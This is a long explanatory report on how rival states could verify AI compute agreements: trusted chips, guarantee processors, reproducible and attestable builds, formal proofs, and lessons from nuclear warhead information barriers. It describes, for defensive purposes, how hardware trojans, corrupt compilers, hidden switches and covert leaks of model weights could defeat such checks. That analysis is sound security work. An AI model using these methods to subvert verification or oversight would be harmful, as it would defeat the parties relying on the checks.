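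The drawback is that a chip with fewer, larger transistors does less work per second and uses more electricity for each calculation. Among the chips that Puschner and colleagues examined, the 28-nanometre one has about seven times as many cells per square millimetre as the 90-nanometre one, and leading-edge chips have many more. Harack and colleagues expect the performance loss to be worst for AI processors and the network hardware between them, since these have improved most in recent years.

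90-nanometre chips are impractical for training or running large models, but they would be adequate for small jobs such as storing a key, computing a hash or comparing two numbers. Nuclear inspectors have also favoured simple processors. It is harder to use such chips in a device that inspects all the traffic between AI chips, because of the amount of data. The two sides might have to accept slower links or check only a random part of the traffic.

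### Open roots of trust

The two sides can start from published designs. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a security chip that can hold keys and check the first code a machine runs. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a similar design for a block inside a larger processor. Anyone can read either design, suggest corrections or have a chip made from it.

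Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider such open projects promising for international use. By contrast, manufacturers often tie commercial security modules closely to their own secret products, design them to resist attackers less dangerous than states, and rush them to market. Most buyers cannot judge how secure the modules are. Open projects can take more time and let more experts examine the work, though Aarne and Petrie note that these projects usually have limited resources, which governments could easily increase.

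An open design shows what a chip should contain, but a particular chip may not match it. Dorschel and colleagues altered Ibex, the processor at the centre of OpenTitan. Even if Ibex's published design were correct, a foundry's copy could give all programs full access. The two sides would still need to inspect or witness the manufacture, but the chip would be small enough to make this practical.

A separate OpenTitan chip would also be easier to inspect than a Caliptra block inside a leading-edge GPU. Inspectors could order the OpenTitan chip on an older process and destroy most of the batch in examining it. The Caliptra block would be as hard to examine as the rest of the GPU.

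### FlexHEG and international trust

Aarne and Petrie's report is part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal for a device that both sides could trust to control an AI chip. An extra "guarantee processor" would check the AI chip's instructions and data transfers, and a secure enclosure around both would reveal or resist tampering. The AI chip could remain an unverified leading-edge product, because it could communicate only through the guarantee processor. Ansari points out that this design creates a single point of failure and that nobody has yet determined how much it would slow the AI chip down.

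The scheme would then depend on the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would quickly set an interim standard based on existing technology, then agree on a permanent design and supervise production. They describe several ways to reach a design that rivals would accept.

States could review an existing chip design and demand a reason for each choice. Reviewers may still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie give the example of two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws. A very suspicious state might therefore insist that the rivals develop a new design together. A participant who wanted a particular component would then have to explain why it was better than the alternatives, and the others could refuse any choice that seemed to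 have another purpose.

If the rivals can't cooperate even that much, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so each side would need to trust only [its own chips](#).

This would raise the cost, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip in Aarne and Petrie's illustration. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

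Like other forms of redundancy, the arrangement protects results better than secrets. If one processor printed a false "compliant", its output would not match its partner's and the device would lock. But if it sent the weights out by another route, such as a faint radio signal, the comparison would not detect the leak. Either bloc could also shut the device down at any time by making its own processor give a different output. The part that compares the outputs needs an enclosure that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs.

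Aarne and Petrie expect physical protection to be the hardest part to agree on. A mathematical proof can show that a circuit's logic follows its specification, but no similar proof exists for a tamper-resistant box, so they think the enclosure may need a new joint design even if the processor does not. Ansari suggests doing as nuclear inspectors do and aiming for enclosures that reveal tampering instead of ones that nobody can break. Like other forms of detection, this would help the verifier more than the prover.

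### The H20 dispute

A dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip shows how a state may behave when it cannot check foreign hardware. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported AI chips.

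NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued against building in kill switches, saying hackers could exploit them. The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and NVIDIA did not publish the chip's full design, so outsiders could not confirm the suspicion or the denial. In August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work.

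Security may not have been the only motive, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and the summons came during a wider trade dispute with the United States. Still, the regulator could act against the chip without finding a trojan. The American proposals for location tracking made its suspicion plausible, although their stated purpose was to enforce export rules. A treaty that relied on similar features would face the same suspicion unless China could examine them and probably help design them.

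## Verifying the software

Software is easier to inspect than a chip because both sides can copy it perfectly and examine the copies without destroying anything. But an attestation report identifies software only by a hash. The hash is useful to a rival only if both sides can read the source code, that code produces exactly the program with this hash, and the program does what it should. Similarly, Lilly (2026) writes of Meta's own servers in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* that a reported hash is meaningful only if somebody else can independently reproduce the expected value.

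### From source code to binary

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Measured boot computes a hash of this binary. Binaries are much harder to understand than source code, so reviewers read the source code and then need to know that the binary came from it.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which attackers exploited this gap. In 2020, attackers broke into a server where SolarWinds compiled its network software and added their own code. The source code stayed clean, but the compiled program was altered, and many companies and government agencies installed it. In 2024, developers discovered a malicious file hidden in the download package of XZ Utils, a compression tool. The file was not in the public source repository.

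Two states could guard against this by each compiling the source code and comparing hashes. Normally the hashes would differ even if nobody had cheated, because compilers and related tools often write details into the binary such as the date, the name of the folder where they ran, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the binary contains a trojan.

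A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment gets the same binary, bit for bit. To achieve this, programmers set a fixed date, sort file lists and compile in a sealed environment that hides most details of the machine.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 software packages from Nix, taken from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and compared the results with the binaries that the project had originally published. Apart from a dip in 2020, the share that matched ranged from 69% to 91% and tended to rise over time. An update to pip, Python's installation tool, caused the dip by reducing the share of matching Python packages to 6%. That share had recovered to 98% by 2023.

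About 15% of the mismatched packages that the researchers analysed contained a build date. The other causes they could detect automatically, such as a record of the machine's processor core count, were much rarer, and about 80% of the mismatches had none of these causes. Most repairs seem to have been accidental, since the programmers never mentioned reproducibility in 93 of the 100 that the researchers examined.

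Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has worked on the problem for over a decade. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in its next release matched in May 2026. That month, Debian began to block new packages that don't reproduce and existing ones that stop reproducing, though the release team allows exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*).

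Levsen's figure comes from rebuilding each package in the environment that Debian recorded when it first compiled the package. The Reproducible Builds project also runs a stress test that varies the environment, and 95.4% of packages pass. Gevers argues that the first test, though easier, matters more to users because it covers the binaries they install. It is also more relevant to two states, since they can agree on the environment in advance.

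Even a few per cent of unexplained binaries is too many for a checking machine, because a single one can hide a trojan. On Levsen's example computer, 60 of 2,268 packages did not reproduce. But a checking machine needs far fewer packages than an ordinary computer, and the two sides could leave out or repair any that don't reproduce.

Digital signatures inside the software can make two builds differ, as when a phone's system image contains a signed bootloader. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that many signature methods use a secret random number, and that making it predictable could expose the signing key. The two sides could instead create the signature once and copy it into both builds.

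### A compiler that hides its own alteration

If two states use the same corrupt compiler, their binaries can match and still both contain a trojan. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this danger in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it made that program accept a secret password as well. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself, and then removed them from the source code.

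Compilers usually compile their own new versions. Thompson's second change made the compiler detect its own source code and put both changes into the new binary. He could then delete both changes from the source code. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which corrupted the password program. Thompson warned that the same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, and would be even harder to find in the lowest layers, such as a processor's microcode.

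Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler from a different origin. Suppose the two sides want to test compiler A, which was compiled from its own source code, and they have an unrelated compiler T:

1. They compile A's source code with T. The result, B, contains different instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave in the same way.
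2. They use B to compile A's source code again.
3. They compare this second result with A's binary, bit for bit.

Wheeler explains the logic with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. A and B come from the same source code, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same file. If A contains Thompson's trick, T won't have put the trick into B, and the comparison in step 3 will fail.

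The method assumes that neither T nor the machine running it has been altered in a way that affects the test. T must also be able to compile the language A is written in, and A must always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler showed that the method works on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler.

This suits rivals because each state can choose its own T, and only that state needs to trust it. T can be slow, and a state can keep it secret. If an American T and a Chinese T both reproduce A, an alteration could survive only if both contained it.

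Another defence is to start with almost no software. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, the free-software project Guix describes how it builds more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 converts pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) into bytes, so its source code is its own binary written as 714 digits, with comments. Guix therefore counts the binary as source code. An inspector can check every instruction by hand. Hex0 then builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, until the chain reaches a simple compiler and finally GCC.

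Guix still needs an existing operating system and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to run these steps. Another project has replaced the operating system with a tiny kernel (an operating system's core), also written in hexadecimal digits, which starts on an otherwise empty machine and builds a larger kernel. A processor still has to run the instructions, so a hardware trojan could corrupt the whole chain.

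### Attestable builds

Reproducible builds take work to set up and maintain, and they don't help a party that isn't allowed to see the source code. Hugenroth and colleagues propose having a trusted execution environment compile the code and sign a report on what it did.

A small observer program starts inside the TEE, followed by a sandbox that isolates the build. The sandbox downloads the source code and gives its hash to the observer before the project's own build scripts run, because a malicious script could otherwise change the record of the source code. When the build finishes, the observer receives the binary's hash, and the TEE signs a statement that links this hash to the source code and to the software inside the TEE.

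The prototype added 42 seconds of startup time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stronger sandboxes. It could compile the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, without changes to their code. Anyone can check the signed statement almost instantly, but they have to trust the TEE's manufacturer. Anyone who stole the chip's attestation key could sign statements about builds that never happened.

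A further weakness of attestable builds is that somebody has to compile the build tool itself. *Kettle*, another attestable-build system described in a 2026 paper, addresses this by making each of its own versions a reproducible build, so outsiders can check the tool before relying on its reports.

Reproducible and attestable builds can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest compiling the same reproducible program in TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm. If the hashes match, a user can trust the binary as long as at least one of the three TEEs is trustworthy, without having to know which. Two rival states could add a Chinese processor to the set.

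*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a builder for secret code that publishes only the hash of the source code, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the binary. The verifier never receives the code or the binary. This could help a prover that wants to hide how it runs its model, but the certificate doesn't show what the code does. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to read the source code that matches the hash, or the machine would have to confine the program so tightly that its contents didn't matter.

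A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the TEE's manufacturer. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores proofs that a specific compiler turned given source code into a given binary. The two sides would still have to examine that compiler, because a correct proof would show only that it ran as programmed, and Thompson's compiler was programmed to insert the trojan.

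### Public logs of released software

A publisher could compile an honest version for reviewers and send a corrupt one to a single target. Public logs make this harder. The publisher records the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read, and each user's device refuses software whose hash isn't on the list.

The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. With four releases a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

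root = H(H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)))

To show that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The user calculates H(c), combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 such values. A similar proof shows that a new root extends an old one, meaning that nobody has deleted or changed earlier entries.

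The operator could still show different logs to different users. To prevent this, independent witnesses compare the roots they receive. Such a system would be more useful for a treaty with many members and thousands of monitoring devices, because the devices' owners could check that everyone had the same software. Two states with one checking machine hardly need it, since each can keep its own list of approved hashes.

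A log provides evidence of a bad release but doesn't stop it. Hugenroth and colleagues also use their log to publish withdrawals, so that users can identify binaries that came from a compiler or chip with a known flaw.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used many of these ideas since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, a commercial service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple chips and run a cut-down version of Apple's operating system, which has no remote login for administrators. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and looks for the software's measurement in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

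Apple promises to publish the binary of every release it uses for customers' requests, within 90 days of adding it to the log. Researchers can run these binaries in a virtual machine on a Mac, inspect them and confirm that their measurements match the log. Apple has also published the source code of some security components, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

Most of Apple's source code remains secret, so outsiders cannot compile the system and have to study much of it in binary form. They can confirm that Apple gives everyone the same software more easily than they can work out everything it does. Lilly's proposal for WhatsApp goes further by letting outsiders rebuild the Linux kernel from published source code, but it is still a proof of concept.

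Apple also designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the log. It photographs the servers' components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors some of the later checks. A user still has to trust Apple's account of the hardware. Relying on Apple may be acceptable to a customer who mainly fears rogue employees or hackers, but probably not to a rival of the United States.

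The 90-day delay would also be a problem. A customer may be content to discover misconduct afterwards, but a prover needs to inspect the software before loading its weights.

### What expert review finds

Once both sides know which source code they are running, they have to judge whether it does its job. Usually, experts read it, test it and try to break it.

Google's reviews of Intel TDX, which isolates confidential virtual machines on Intel processors, illustrate what this involves. Google rents out computers with these processors, so it wanted to examine them before its customers relied on them. Intel gave Google's engineers access to source code and internal documents. After about nine months of work, the engineers published a report in April 2023 describing 81 possible lines of attack and ten confirmed security flaws. Intel fixed the flaws, the most serious of which could have given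 an attacker control of a highly privileged part of the processor's startup code.

The two companies then spent about five months on a newer version, TDX 1.5, and published the results in February 2026. They found five vulnerabilities and about 35 other bugs and weaknesses. One vulnerability affected virtual machines that move between servers while running. A malicious host could have switched such a machine into debugging mode during the move and read its data.

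Skilled reviewers, with the manufacturer's help, found serious flaws both times. The second review also shows that an earlier review gives limited assurance about features added since, and neither review can show how many flaws remain.

Two independent reviews of the same code would allow a rough estimate. If one team finds a flaws, another finds b, and c flaws appear on both lists, the total is roughly

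N = ab/c

Suppose the American team finds ten flaws, the Chinese team finds eight, and four of these are the same. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 14, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

This calculation requires each side to list every flaw it finds, and rivals have a reason to hide some. Google wanted Intel to repair every flaw, but a verifier that discovered a way to steal the prover's weights might prefer to keep quiet and use it. Each side therefore has to review the code for its own protection and cannot treat the other's silence as evidence that the code is safe.

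### Mathematical proof

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. For example, a function might average two numbers by adding them and halving the result, on a processor that stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. It gives the right answer for 10 and 20. For 200 and 100, the sum is 300, which doesn't fit, so the processor keeps only 44 and the function returns 22 instead of 150. A tester could try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, but with 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs.

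Formal verification replaces such tests with a proof that the code meets a specification for every possible input. The specification here might be "the result is half the sum of the two numbers, rounded down". The proof would fail at the step where the sum must be at most 255, so the programmer can see where the mistake is. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of a proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that keeps programs separate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Roughly 11 of those went into seL4 itself, and most of the rest went into reusable tools and methods. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144.

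Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added interrupts and new memory-management features, designing and programming them took several person-months, but updating the proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. A state that wanted a proof for every update to a checking machine would have to plan for this work.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. In 2013, members of the team and other researchers extended the proof to the binary for one type of processor. They checked that the compiler's output matched the verified C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. This also addresses Thompson's compiler attack, but it takes much more work than comparing two binaries.

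At seL4's rate, proving the correctness of the whole Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines, would take some 90,000 person-years. Much of that code supports devices that a checking machine wouldn't have, but even a small fraction of the kernel would be too much for a team to prove by hand.

#### Proofs written by AI

AI systems might reduce this cost by writing proofs. They make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects a faulty proof regardless of its source. Two rival states could accept a proof from a model that neither trusts, because each can run its own checker.

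In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to whoever writes it. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these tasks were short, and newer models probably have higher success rates.

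Larger programs are a better guide to what a checking machine would need. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean used AI agents to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The agents also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. However, zlib is much simpler than a kernel that manages memory, several processors and a GPU.

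The two sides still have to agree on the specification. If it requires the test program to send out only "compliant" or "violation" but doesn't mention timing, a program could be proven correct and still leak data by varying how long it takes to answer. The two sides also need to check that nobody has added a false assumption, which could be used to prove almost anything. Proof checkers can list the assumptions, which are much shorter than the proof, so the two sides could still review them even if the proof had millions of lines.

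### The software of an AI server

A real AI server falls well short of this standard. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools and of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. NVIDIA keeps the GPU's firmware secret, along with the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver, which programs use to send work to the GPU. The GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so the two sides could not install their own version without NVIDIA's help.

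This firmware handles the GPU's encryption keys and produces its attestation report. Two states can confirm that the firmware's measurement matches NVIDIA's reference value, but they can't trace that value to source code that both have read.

Compilers cause a similar problem. Wheeler's method for testing a compiler requires its source code, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of the program that produces the final instructions for its GPUs, so nobody outside the company can test that program this way. AMD publishes the source code of its GPU compiler, so rivals could examine it more easily, but much of the firmware on AMD's GPUs is closed.

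The table shows which parts of an Intel and NVIDIA server the two sides would have to trust to run a test on secret weights.

| Software | Can both sides read the source code? | Is it in the trusted computing base? |
|---|---|---|
| Test program | Yes, if they agree to it | Yes |
| Operating system in the virtual machine | Yes, with Linux | Yes, but they can remove most of it |
| Intel's TDX module, which manages the virtual machines | Yes | Yes |
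| Processor microcode and lowest-level firmware | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Yes | Yes |
| GPU firmware | No | Yes |
| GPU compiler, mathematical libraries and CUDA software | Partly | For the result, unless a separate processor checks it; for secrecy, unless they have no route out |
| Hypervisor, cluster management, disks and network | Partly | No, if encryption and attestation work as intended |

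The last row depends on the details. Schambach and colleagues found that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing clusters, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. To prevent this, they tie the decryption keys to the application and stop the operating system from copying the application's memory. A checking machine could avoid the problem by not using Kubernetes.

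A small verified kernel could take more software out of the trusted computing base. The CUDA software could run in a compartment with no network access, where a trojan would have difficulty sending out the weights. The trojan could still falsify the result, but a simpler processor could check random samples of the GPU's arithmetic.

Most of the work in running a model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the GPU multiplies A by B and returns C. The checking processor picks a random column x of zeros and ones, then tests whether

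A(Bx) = Cx

If C is wrong, this test exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 independent tests miss it less than once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes a trillion multiplications, while one test takes about 300 million. GPUs round their results, so the checker has to allow small differences. The method also saves less work when the model answers only one question at a time. Still, the method would let the two sides detect most wrong results without reading NVIDIA's compiler or libraries.

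No such calculation can show that the GPU's firmware isn't storing the weights or sending them out. NVIDIA could let experts from both states read the firmware, as Intel did with Google, but the US government would probably object to Chinese reviewers for the same reasons it would object to Chinese inspectors in a chip factory. Without such a review, the two sides would have to treat the GPU as compromised, keep it in a sealed room, and let only the agreed verdict out.

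## Trust in both directions: the record of nuclear arms control

Since the late 1980s, nuclear arms-control engineers have been trying to build a device that processes one side's secret information and reveals only a verdict. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. Warheads contain radioactive material, so a detector can recognise them. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that such measurements would generally also reveal design information that all nuclear states keep secret, such as the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material.

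### Authentication and certification

The host, who owns the warhead, corresponds to the prover in an AI agreement, and the inspector corresponds to the verifier. The detector has to satisfy both. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the reading is true, and certification gives the host confidence that the device reveals only the agreed result.

Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s saw only a detector's green light as confirmation that weapon components were real, according to a story from Alexander Glaser on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. One inspector said the light proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can get a green light whenever it wants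 one. A hidden switch that turns the light green would defeat authentication.

Measures that help with authentication often make certification harder, and vice versa. After the measurement, the inspector wants to take the device home and search it for a switch, but the host will want to keep it because it may still contain secret data. Before the measurement, the host wants to search the device in private for a hidden transmitter, but the host could install a switch at the same time. Whichever side last had the device to itself could have altered it, so the other side has reason to distrust it.

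New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Even so, Russian experts examined a new American model for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News. Hosts stored the equipment between visits and could partly take it apart before an inspection, with the inspector present.

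That storage arrangement makes certification easier but authentication harder. Inspectors can respond with seals, cameras and tests on calibration materials, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists as common practice. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes a newer method, in which inspectors run a detector at many random settings and record its responses as a signature. Once the detector has been at the host's site, the host may have altered it, so inspectors can't add to its original signature. They can still compare the detector with another of the same type, and this comparison exposed representative attempts at tampering.

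Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) suspected that certifying a device supplied by the inspector might be the easier problem when both checks must happen at a site the host controls. They thought achieving both at once might be "an elusive goal".

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a measuring system that takes in secret data and displays only "pass" or "fail". A typical one works like this:

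1. A sensor beside the container turns each gamma ray it detects into an electrical pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A converter turns the height of each pulse into a number.
3. A processor counts the pulses at each energy. The resulting spectrum depends on the material, its mass and its shape, so it is secret.
4. The processor compares the spectrum with criteria that the two sides have agreed.
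5. A green or red light shows the result, and the device erases its data.

The criteria can be attributes, such as the presence of at least a certain mass of plutonium. The two sides then have to negotiate thresholds that don't reveal too much, and a fake made with enough of the right plutonium might pass. The alternative is a template, the recorded spectrum of a reference warhead. Templates work with simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but the template itself is secret and someone has to store it. Inspectors must also believe that the reference warhead is real, so one option is to pick it at random from a deployed missile while they watch.

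### American and Russian work

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on CIVET, one of the earliest information barriers, in the late 1980s. It checked attributes and ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system. Later systems were more complicated. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency check material from weapons without learning secrets. For this, American researchers built a system that measured six attributes, using four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the results. In August 2000, they demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a plutonium weapon component in a container.

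The demonstration showed that an information barrier could measure a secret object and give a simple answer, though it gave the visitors no way to rule out a hidden switch. A later version needed only one computer for the measurements, but that computer ran Windows XP, which made it harder to examine. The barrier itself was a simple 8-bit chip.

Sandia National Laboratories used the template approach in its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). A tamper-proof enclosure contained two computers, a "red" one for the secret data and a "black" one for everything else. Early versions used a commercial analyser outside the enclosure. Sandia later replaced it with a custom one inside, built on a chip whose circuits the designers can configure after manufacture. This gave Sandia control over more of the system, but a foreign inspector would still have had to trust a fairly complex chip and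 the stored template.

Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, report that the US government set up expert groups on information barriers in January 1999 and on authentication in September 2000. Work on the same questions was still going on 18 years later.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway started the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them developed an information barrier together. Britain had a legal reason for secrecy as well as a military one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it from helping other countries make nuclear weapons.

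Their first device detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for the material in a weapon. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts from an invented nuclear state and the British playing the inspectors. The second device measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium, which helps distinguish weapons material from most of the plutonium in used reactor fuel. Its custom modules used commercial parts, including a modern 8-bit microcontroller (a small computer on one chip). The two countries published the software and circuit diagrams.

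Because the two sides designed the device together, each could ask what every part was for. But the diagrams don't show what is inside the microcontroller, and the exercise was between allies and used a cobalt source, so it couldn't show whether rivals would accept the device for a real warhead. The inspectors would also have needed other evidence that the object was a weapon, since the first device could confirm only that it contained cobalt.

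### The 6502 prototype

Kütt and Glaser deliberately chose an old processor, the 6502, a chip from the 1970s that powered early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a large working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that a chip this limited leaves little room for a backdoor. They also consider it implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection system nobody had yet designed.

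Their prototype is an Apple IIe with two added circuit boards and a standard gamma-ray detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 broad energy ranges. It then compares the counts with the template by calculating

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in range i and Tᵢ is the template's count. If the template has 100 counts in a range, a measurement of 110 adds 1 to the total and a measurement of 150 adds 25. Objects pass if the total is below an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their tests. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes.

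The researchers tested the device on a mock warhead containing a cobalt source, then made a "fake" by adding a weak caesium source. They measured each version 150 times, and the totals for the real and fake objects were clearly separate. A very simple processor can therefore tell the two apart, at least with these sources. The researchers didn't test the device on a nuclear weapon or ask a rival state to accept it.

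The inspector would also have to confirm that the 6502 in the machine is genuine. A company still makes the chip, and a forger with a leading-edge factory could fit more than a billion transistors into the same area. A microscope should expose such a forgery, because the original's features are thousands of nanometres wide. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray inspection and ways of proving a chip's age. The two sides would also have to check the ready-made power module and the converter chip on the added boards.

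### Many copies and a random draw

Arms-control engineers often propose making many copies of a device and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. This avoids the problem of inspecting a used device, since the inspector can examine copies that have never been near a warhead.

Suppose the two sides make 20 devices, numbered 0 to 19. Each side commits to a secret number, and then both reveal their numbers. They add the two numbers, divide by 20 and take the remainder. If the numbers are 13 and 15, they use device 8. Neither side can steer the result. They draw another ten for the inspector's laboratory, and the host can take apart the remaining nine.

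If the host has put a switch in one device, there is a 5% chance that this device is the one used. If it has altered two, there is about a 4.7% chance that one is used and the other is not examined in the laboratory. With three altered devices, the host's chance of success falls to 3.2%. The host has similar protection against a hidden transmitter, but it may consider even a 5% risk of losing a weapon design too high.

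As with sampled chips, the laboratory has to recognise every alteration, which is easier with a 6502. A flaw that both sides missed in the shared design would be in all 20 copies. The two sides also have to guard the chosen device together from the draw until the end of the measurement, because a host left alone with it for a night could still add the switch.

### Doing without digital electronics

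Some researchers have tried to avoid the processor altogether. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into bubbles. In such a scheme, the host secretly preloads the detectors with a negative of the genuine warhead's image. If the warhead would produce 300 bubbles at one point and 700 at another, the host preloads 700 and 300. Measuring a genuine warhead then brings both points to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake would give uneven counts.

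The host might instead preload the detectors with a negative of the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use on the object under test and which to use on a trusted reference warhead. The method replaces trust in a processor with a random choice, but it still needs a genuine reference warhead. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed protecting the data instead with a physical version of a hash that uses no electronics or software.

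A newer device keeps the electronics but makes them analogue. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) sent pulses of neutrons through uranium plates. Different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons arrive sooner, so the arrival times show which kind is present. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness disguises the counts, so the inspector can compare two objects without learning what either contains.

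The circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test separately, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. It distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real weapon, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still swap in a malicious part. They haven't worked out a certification procedure, and the detector, cables and neutron generator also need checking.

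### Is simplicity the lesson?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, writes that three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides trust failed at anything beyond extremely minimal single-purpose chips. He quotes "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation appears to come from the 2016 paper by Kemp and colleagues, to which he links. That paper is a proposal for avoiding electronics, not a review of the field, so Kemp and colleagues had an interest in stressing the problem.

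Others broadly agree with the quoted sentence. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, who tried to put an information barrier on commercial equipment, still describe an authenticatable barrier as the crux of warhead verification. Kowitt and colleagues write that inspectors cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres. Researchers have found many planted changes at that scale, so this claim is probably too strong for chips that inspectors are allowed to destroy, but it holds for a chip that has to keep working.

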